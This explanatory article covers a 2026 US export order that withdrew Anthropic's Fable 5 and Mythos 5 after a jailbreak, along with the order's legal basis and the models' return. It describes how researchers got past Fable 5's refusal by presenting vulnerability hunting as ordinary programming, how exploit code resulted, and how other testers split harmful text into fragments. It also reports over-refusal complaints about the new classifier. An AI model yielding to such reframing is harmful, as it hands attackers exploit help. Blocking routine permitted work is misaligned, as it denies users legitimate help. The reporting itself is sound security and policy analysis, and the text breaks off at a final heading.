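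Anthropic took a few hours to comply. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, could still use Fable 5 at 9:01pm. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58pm. The next attempt, at 9:59pm, returned an error message that Fable 5 was not available and a recommendation to use Opus 4.8, an older model. Willison's log covers only his own connection, so other customers may have lost access a little earlier or later, but Axios also puts the shutdown at about 10pm.

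The shutdown came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter and roughly a day after Jassy's calls. Even California's quick action against Cruise had taken 22 days.

### Why Americans lost access too

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) first reported that the order applied to every location outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside the country. The order did not require Anthropic to switch anything off, and in principle the company could have kept serving Americans at home.

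Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could have blocked connections from abroad, as OpenAI blocked those from Italy in 2023, but this would not have stopped a French student in Boston from using Fable 5. The government treated such access as an export under the *deemed export* rule, which counts giving controlled technology to a foreign national as sending it abroad, even if this happens inside the United States. Lawyers dispute whether the rule covers people who only send questions to a model. Many people also used Fable 5 through other companies' products, such as GitHub's Copilot, and Anthropic presumably knew even less about them.

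Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could have faced penalties if any foreign user had kept access. With more time, it might have asked customers to prove their citizenship instead.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, wherever they worked. The summary in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) mentions them explicitly. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology and security researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out", since it kept even British and Canadian staff from doing research on the models. The order may also have kept some of Anthropic's engineers from working on the flaw that the government wanted fixed.

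According to the Anthropic source, officials had demanded that the models be withdrawn for everyone hours before that happened. The demand failed, but an order limited to foreigners led to the full withdrawal, so officials can hardly have been surprised by the result.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 and other models software that contained security flaws, some publicly known and others planted by the researchers. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as ordinary programming. This description comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who read the report at Anthropic's request.

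Anthropic says it repeated the experiment with other models, and that three less capable ones (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7) found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, cutting off Fable 5 did not keep attackers from getting anything in the report, because they could have used a model that was still on sale. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, so no order could have withdrawn it.

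Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known flaws, and its 30 June account added that an exploit had been demonstrated.

Moussouris agreed with Anthropic that the government had overreacted. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had asked for what defenders need every day, which is to find a flaw, fix it, and test the fix. In her view, this was not a bypass, and removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software. She described the resulting code as scripts for testing repairs, while Anthropic described a demonstration of an exploit. These may be the same code, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack it is meant to stop.

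Moussouris is well qualified to judge. She set up the Pentagon's first programme to reward people for reporting security flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her as its reviewer, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the order, and about 100 security professionals signed it. According to Moussouris, colleagues who signed it had not read the report, so the letter is weak evidence about this jailbreak, though it is good evidence of their views on AI and security in general.

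Her argument also has a gap, because an ability that defenders need can still be harmful. Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for weaknesses in other people's software. Anthropic itself had decided that Fable 5 should refuse such requests, and the researchers got around the refusal. Anthropic later blocked the technique, though this caused some problems for ordinary programmers.

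Anthropic responds that it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a minor bypass of the classifiers will usually give a user only harmless or borderline material. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique reached one such borderline task and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Before the launch, testers found no universal jailbreak.

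The officials were comparing the models' overall capabilities rather than individual outputs. One told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. By that standard, it matters little that a weaker model can produce the same output. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and only the safeguards keep the public from using its most dangerous abilities. A small flaw in those safeguards might lead to a larger one.

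This is a reasonable worry, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not fully answer it. The comparison shows that Amazon's results were unremarkable, but not how far a determined attacker could have taken the technique. The report, as Moussouris describes it, does not show this either, because the researchers already knew where the flaws were. Mythos had alarmed governments because it could find unknown flaws and chain them together, and the report contains no sign of Fable 5 doing either.

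In the calls on 12 June, officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous abilities, but they have not backed this up in public. Their worry would be more convincing if they had published tests showing that the technique led to something worse. The best available check comes from the government's own testers at CAISI, who examined both the original and the repaired safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, but inventing it would be risky in a post about working more closely with the government. On balance, the jailbreak was probably minor.

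### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Much of the officials' case concerned Anthropic's behaviour. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that its people were "overly confident". The source said "this would have never happened" if they had fixed the problem or paused access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official with the same complaint. Others told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

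David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and had often attacked Anthropic, gave the fullest on-the-record account. He wrote on X that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. In his view, Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Sacks denied the Pentagon dispute had played any part. A source close to Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

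The two sides contradict each other on several other points.

| Question | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| When did officials first threaten export controls? | About two weeks before the order, over the telecommunications company (the White House, to Axios) | On Friday 12 June (a person close to Anthropic, in The Spokesman-Review) |
| Did Anthropic hold back the names of organisations with access to Mythos? | It took days to identify the new ones (officials, in The Spokesman-Review) | It did not withhold the telecommunications company's name (the same person) |
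| Did officials warn Anthropic before the ultimatum? | They talked with the company for hours early on Friday (an official, to Axios) | They had never told it of a national security threat (a source familiar with Anthropic, to Nolan) |
| Did Anthropic treat the matter as urgent afterwards? | Its experts reached Washington only on Sunday night (an official, in The Spokesman-Review) | Senior staff met officials online throughout the weekend (a spokesperson, in the same story) |

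Some of these contradictions may be smaller than they look, since officials could have talked to Anthropic about a jailbreak all morning without calling it a threat to national security. The accounts of when the government first threatened to use export controls are harder to reconcile. If the White House is right, Anthropic knew of the threat when it launched Fable 5, and the company looks careless for being so confident on Friday. If Anthropic's source is right, the company had only a few hours to take in a threat that no AI developer had faced before.

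Both sides accept that Anthropic kept Fable 5 running until the letter came. Whether it refused to *fix* the jailbreak is less clear, and perhaps less important, since it could not have done much in 90 minutes. To repair it, Anthropic eventually had to train a new classifier, which it announced at the end of June. The only step it could certainly have taken by 2:30pm was to switch the models off. The main disagreement is therefore about what a company should do while the evidence is in dispute. The officials wanted Anthropic to pause the model before arguing its case. Anthropic thought that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry.

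The officials' position is sensible if a pause is short and the danger may be grave. A company that has warned for months about what its model could do if misused should expect officials to take a report of a jailbreak seriously. But anyone who asks for a pause should at least say what the danger is, and by Anthropic's account the officials did not. A smaller step, such as blocking the model from all security-related programming for the weekend, might have satisfied both sides, though it is unclear whether anyone proposed one.

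Officials also gave reporters reasons that had little to do with Amazon's report. One person told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The claim rests on this single unnamed source, who did not say which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter mentions Chinese military intelligence, but as a future risk.

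An official told the Post that before lifting the controls, the administration wanted better protection against jailbreaks in Fable 5 and a full account of everyone who had received Mythos. The second demand was unrelated to the jailbreak and stemmed from the earlier dispute over the telecommunications company. Amazon's report set off the order, but several agencies had already been looking for a reason to act.

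### Amazon's interests

Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it. It has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to add up to $20 billion, according to GeekWire. Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips, and Amazon's cloud customers could use Fable 5 until the shutdown. Amazon also sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and the newsletter writer aicentral points out in *Investor and Informant* that the order affected none of them.

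A government crackdown on Anthropic threatened the value of Amazon's own stake in the company, which had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon also lost a model that it was selling to its customers. Concern about security is a simpler explanation for why Amazon spoke up than a wish to hurt a rival, since Amazon runs computer systems for many companies and governments and would be an obvious target for attackers with a better hacking tool. Jassy's remark to Bessent that all the leading models worried him fits this explanation.

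It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government to respond as it did. Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew how bad relations between Anthropic and the administration were. After the order, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

We can weigh Amazon's motives because its role became public within days. At least five other companies also called officials, but nobody has named them, so outsiders cannot judge what they stood to gain. They may have included direct competitors with no stake in Anthropic.

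## The legal basis of the June 2026 order

In June 2026 the United States had no law written for recalling AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead used export controls, which require companies to get the government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people. These rules work well enough for shipments of computer chips, but it is much less clear that they cover a foreigner typing a question into a chatbot, and no court has decided the matter.

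### Export controls and "is informed" letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" products, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. Unlike earlier export-control statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations.

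The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, whether or not it is written down. Emailing a blueprint abroad can therefore be an export.

Under the deemed export rule, a company in Texas that shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its own office has exported it to India. The rule applies to "foreign persons", which roughly means people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

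Normally the Commerce Department publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether their product is on it. With an "is informed" letter, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public restrictions often followed.

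### What Lutnick ordered

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. In the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model, whatever the destination. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions that needed a licence:

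- sending the model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States

The requirement had no end date. Anthropic could apply for a licence through the department's usual online portal.

Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both identify the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, which lets the Commerce Secretary control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which shows that Congress had "is informed" letters in mind. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never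 used this power before, according to the Miami Herald.

The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the regulations. The section's general rule requires a company to get a licence if it *knows* that its product is intended for military intelligence in certain countries. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela among them. Under paragraph (b), a company without that knowledge also needs a licence once BIS tells it that there is an unacceptable risk of its product ending up with military intelligence.

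Both provisions apply only to exports and transfers. If a foreign customer can use a hosted model without anyone exporting or transferring it, neither provision covers that customer.

### One prompt from Toronto

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question and gets an answer generated on a server in the United States. Has Anthropic exported anything?

It has not exported the model. The weights stay on the server, and the programmer never sees them or the source code. (A copy that a cloud partner runs in a foreign data centre is different, because someone has to send the weights there.)

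The answer does cross the border, and it might itself be controlled technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised this possibility soon after the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he noted that the regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. On this theory, only some answers could be exports, such as working attack code sent to Toronto. But Lutnick restricted the models, not particular kinds of answers, and he didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build or use.

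When Anthropic runs its software on its own machines for a customer abroad, it is most naturally described as performing a service. For years the Commerce Department saw it this way too. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives neither the source code nor the underlying technology. According to Mayer Brown, companies relied on these opinions widely, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. That January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

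If the programmer flies to Boston and asks the same question there, the relevant rule is the deemed export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to her. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read, so a company may generally give her a complete working copy of a program in object code without making a deemed export. It would be odd if letting her use a program over the internet counted as one.

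The government has a much stronger legal case for applying the order to Anthropic's own foreign engineers, at least those who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that access to them is probably a release. The order may therefore have been lawful when applied to a British researcher at Anthropic but unlawful when applied to a British customer.

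If Lutnick's reading is right, customers may also have to worry about their own exports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that a deemed export could occur when a foreign employee uses an internal tool that passes requests to a controlled model, perhaps without knowing which model is answering.

### The government's case

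Officials have said little publicly about their legal reasoning, so the fullest arguments for the order come from lawyers outside the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case persuasive, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading AI model is exactly the kind of dual-use product they exist for. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later, because a company can restore a model suspended by mistake but nobody can take back an attack tool the model has already given away.

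This is a good argument for having a fast recall power, but it doesn't show that the 2018 act contains one. Rozenshtein suggests that if the government may control dangerous answers as exports, and Anthropic's safeguards can't reliably prevent those answers, the government might justify blocking all foreign access as the only way to stop them. The legality of the order would then depend partly on how well the safeguards worked. The available evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor, which weakens this justification, though the government may have had tests that it didn't publish.

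The Commerce Department could also argue that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer of it. In *distillation*, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies do this to its models. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this argument by comparing access to a model with access to object code. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, but the regulations don't treat giving someone the object code as a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic, but it would be less convincing if distillation turned out to be much easier than recovering source code.

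The R Street Institute doubts that export controls suit software at all, because such controls depend on physical chokepoints where officials can track goods by serial number. The objection is fair for open-weight models. But a hosted model has an effective chokepoint in the servers that run it, as Anthropic showed when it cut off every user within five hours of receiving the letter.

The government would also expect help from judges, who are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. Two rulings on the Pentagon's earlier measures against Anthropic suggest that courts may defer to the government, but not always. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for its public criticism, without a credible threat to support the label, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l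 Security 'Blank Check'*. Although the government had by then submitted the documents meant to justify its actions, the judge wrote, "The record is slim," in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington held that national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

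Neither case was about export controls, but the only known lawsuit against the June order began in the federal trial court in Washington, and an appeal from there would have gone to the court that sided with the Pentagon.

Judicial deference would help the government most on how dangerous Fable 5 was. It would help less on what "export" means, because that depends on the wording of a law, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide such questions themselves and not simply accept an agency's reading.

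### Foreign intelligence and a missing procedure

Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. "Is informed" letters to chip companies typically name particular customers. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using this provision to justify a worldwide licence requirement, and Lutnick didn't explain how military intelligence services would use the models.

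The government can reply that the provision also covers diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account with a Canadian address, and Anthropic would have trouble noticing, so a ban covering only users in China would be easy to get around. This is reasonable, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government's concern some factual basis. But diversion is a weaker reason for covering Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company knows by name. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

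The other provision, section 4817, has a procedural problem. It lets the secretary control technology that the government has "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires several departments to identify emerging technologies together, through a process that includes public comment. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process before it treated the two models as an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip this step. In their letter, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked for the technical tests behind the order and the criteria Anthropic would have to meet to get it lifted.

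Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that no interagency review was required. According to S&P Global, his reason was that the State, Defense and Energy departments have to review licence applications but don't have to approve "is informed" letters. This was only a partial answer, because identifying emerging technologies is a different procedure. Kessler also said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He left it to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to explain the evaluation.

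Congress allowed interim controls for technology that the government has already identified. Unless some earlier identification covered the two models, the order seems to have a serious defect, even though the government could argue that interim controls would be useless if officials first had to wait for public comments.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, wrote that Lutnick's letter "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. The letter required a licence to export, transfer or release the models. If answering a foreigner's question is none of these, Anthropic could have obeyed the letter and kept serving its customers.

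The department clearly meant to restrict access. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These organisations presumably only used the model remotely, so the exemption would have been pointless if remote use needed no licence. The department's intention doesn't make a service an export, but Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by relying on that argument.

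Phillips-Robins also objected that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Mayer Brown, the Harvard Law Review essay and a Bureau of Industry and Security summary of the regulations point to other legal routes the government might have taken, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind many US sanctions. None of these routes fits a worldwide recall well.

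| Legal route | What it might cover | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adding AI models to the public control list, perhaps in its holding category, 0Y521 | All models above a stated technical threshold, whichever company made them | Officials would have to define the threshold, and remote use might still not be an export |
| Section 744.6, on support by US persons | Help for foreign military intelligence, perhaps including services | It would not justify cutting off anyone else |
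| Sanctions under IEEPA | Services as well as goods; sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services | Congress has excluded "informational materials", and there is no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter |
| Executive Order 13873, on threats to US communications technology | Foreign adversaries' use of weaknesses in American systems | The order targets imports, not exports |

In January 2025, the Biden administration prepared a control list entry for model weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The Trump administration therefore had no published standard to apply when it wanted to restrict a model a year later.

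### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and computer code can count as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on his source code. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

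These cases would most help a developer who wanted to publish a model's weights, though weights are harder to defend as expression than source code. They help a customer of Fable 5 less, because the customer never receives code. The customer would have to argue that the model's answers are speech that people have a right to receive, which is a newer and less certain claim.

The export regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated (section 734.7). The Harvard Law Review essay traces this exception to First Amendment values and says Anthropic could plausibly rely on it. If giving someone access to Fable 5 counts as releasing the model, Anthropic had arguably released it to the general public on 9 June, three days before the order, and the exception might apply. If it does not count, the order never covered ordinary users. The government could answer that the public could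 use Fable 5 but not copy it or pass it on, so nobody had disseminated the software itself.

Anthropic might have done better by claiming retaliation. The First Amendment also forbids the government to punish a company for what it has said, even by using a power it could otherwise use. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. He also quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. As evidence against retaliation, officials had received a specific report of a jailbreak, and they lifted the order after Anthropic fixed it and made some commitments. Retaliation would probably have been harder to prove here than in the Pentagon case.

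### Why no court ruled on the order

A company that receives an "is informed" letter can apply for a licence, negotiate with the department or sue. Suing is harder than it would be against most federal agencies, because Congress exempted export controls under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act. People usually challenge agencies under that law, which lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly goes beyond what the 2018 act allows, but it can't win by showing only that officials had weak reasons.

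Anthropic negotiated rather than going to court. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it would have been without its best models for as long as a case lasted. When a customer sued, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the situation quickly, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

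The customer was Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal court in Washington to strike down the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed that the order exceeded the 2018 act and IEEPA, and that losing Fable 5 threatened the company's survival. The second claim may be exaggerated, since Legion could still use Anthropic's older models and models from Anthropic's competitors. But the lawsuit would have forced the government to defend its reading of "export" before a judge.

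That never happened. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirements on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July.

The order therefore sets no judicial precedent. The next company to receive such a letter can raise every objection Legion raised, and the government can repeat its theory in a better-drafted letter. When Lutnick withdrew the requirements, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

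If a court heard such a case, an order that kept foreign employees away from a model's weights would probably survive. An order against ordinary users abroad would be less likely to survive, unless Congress had by then extended export controls to remote access. But even a company with a good case might not find it worth suing. The California judge ruled on the Pentagon's label about six months after the government imposed it, while the Fable 5 recall lasted 18 days. A court can suspend an order sooner, but a company can't count on that, and its customers may leave in the meantime.

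Kessler seemed untroubled by the open legal questions when he testified in July. According to S&P Global, when he was asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with voluntary testing, he said that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models and that companies now knew this.

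## What it took to bring the models back

No court ruled on the order, so Anthropic had to persuade the Commerce Department to lift it, which took 18 days. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a stricter safety classifier and made a series of promises to the government. The classifier dealt with the jailbreak that had prompted the order, but most of the promises were about other things.

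### Eighteen days of talks

On Sunday 14 June, two days after the shutdown, the security professionals led by Alex Stamos addressed their open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the signatories argued that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), however, people familiar with Amazon's worry said that the jailbreak let Fable 5 write "proofs of concept", code that shows how to exploit a flaw.

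On Monday senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department. Willison (2026) passed on reports that the group included the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, the head of safeguards Dave Orr, and Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangerous abilities in Anthropic's models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026) reported that a company spokesperson said afterwards that both sides were working quickly towards a solution. But AFP's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* (2026) cited a person close to the talks who said that the two sides were not yet discussing ending the restrictions.

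Sending engineers could help settle what the jailbreak could do, but no technical demonstration could settle officials' other complaints, which were about Anthropic's attitude and who had access to Mythos. In a proposal given to Lutnick by Thursday 18 June, Anthropic promised closer communication with the administration and faster fixes for security problems, according to an unnamed source cited by GMT8 Press (2026). If this is right, Anthropic offered at least some of the later terms itself.

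The company also changed its negotiator. Lutnick had addressed the 12 June order to Dario Amodei, but he addressed his 26 June letter to Tom Brown, a co-founder in charge of the company's computing power. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) credits Brown with repairing the relationship through several conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross, and reports that personality clashes had made the dispute worse.

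In the 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. The list of partners included more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes Lutnick as saying that he could change the list "at any time" and that all other licence requirements remained in effect "until further notice".

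Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could limit the risk from Mythos 5 by choosing who used it. Fable 5 was a product for the general public, so its safety depended on its classifiers, which Amazon's researchers had just got around.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirements for both models. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law required approval. On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide in Anthropic's apps and on its developer platform, and the cloud companies restored it soon after.

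From 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 abroad, but it announced the same day that it had restored the model only for a set of US organisations. It was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, in the US and abroad. The government therefore still had a say in who could use Mythos 5 after giving up its formal power to decide.

### The new classifier

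Anthropic trained the new classifier to detect the technique in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older model Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure comes from Anthropic and covers one technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new variations. Even a 1% failure rate could matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse in past conversations, so it might notice a user who tried the same thing a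 hundred times.

The classifier also blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic explains why by sorting requests by how dangerous they look. Some are clearly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find security flaws, which could come from a defender or an attacker. Most programming requests are harmless. A classifier set to block only the harmful and ambiguous requests would miss some of them, so Anthropic has it also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless.

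Safeguards with a wide margin also interfere with ordinary work. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model. At launch it conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", according to CyberScoop.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique had reached only one of the tasks in the margin. To block the technique, Anthropic therefore had to train a classifier to more reliably catch what it considered routine defensive work, which was almost certain to cause some extra false alarms. A programmer who asks the model to fix a piece of code may own the code or may be looking for a way into somebody else's system, and when the two requests are identical, the classifier can only block both or allow both.

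Because attackers are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can also block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. In an invented example, attackers send 100 of every million programming requests. A classifier catches 99 of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless requests. If a stricter setting doubles the false alarms to catch the last malicious request, it blocks another 10,000 harmless ones. That may be worth it if the malicious request could help shut down a power grid, but not if an older model would have answered it anyway.

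Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but did not say how much more often. Within days of the return, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, according to the newsletter article *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. They reported tighter limits on coding and refusals of basic biology questions. The new classifier may explain the coding limits but probably not the biology refusals, because Fable 5 already blocked nearly all biology questions when Anthropic launched it.

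Katie Moussouris, the security expert who had read Amazon's report for Anthropic, predicted in June that any repair would weaken the model for defenders. She argued in July that this had happened, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Large, well-connected organisations can use Mythos 5, but most organisations will never qualify for it, and those that don't often need the most help. When they try to fix their software with Fable 5, they may now get a weaker model's answer. She also expected other American developers to make their safeguards more sensitive so that the government would not single them out.

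Anthropic said it would reduce the false alarms over the following weeks. Its August update for biology suggests this is possible, but false alarms may be harder to reduce in security. Repairing a security flaw and exploiting it both begin with finding it, whereas a question about a lab result seldom resembles one from someone building a weapon.

### Did the repair make anyone safer?

Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, now answers blocked requests. In Anthropic's own tests, it had matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples. If those tests are right, someone who repeats Amazon's experiment can still get much the same result.

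The repair could still help in cases that Amazon did not test. Fable 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8, so the same trick might have exposed flaws in other software that Opus 4.8 would miss. Passing the request to the older model removes this advantage. The size of the benefit depends on how far an attacker could have taken the technique, which officials and Anthropic never settled in public.

According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's CAISI found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" both before and after the repair. These testers have found flaws before. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how they and their British counterparts found universal jailbreaks in the company's safeguards, including one that split harmful text into harmless-looking fragments. If they thought equally well of the safeguards Fable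 5 had on 12 June, their findings do little to justify taking the model offline.

But we have only Anthropic's summary of their conclusions. A few days after the 2 June executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. A published evaluation could have shown whether the repair mattered.

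### What Anthropic promised

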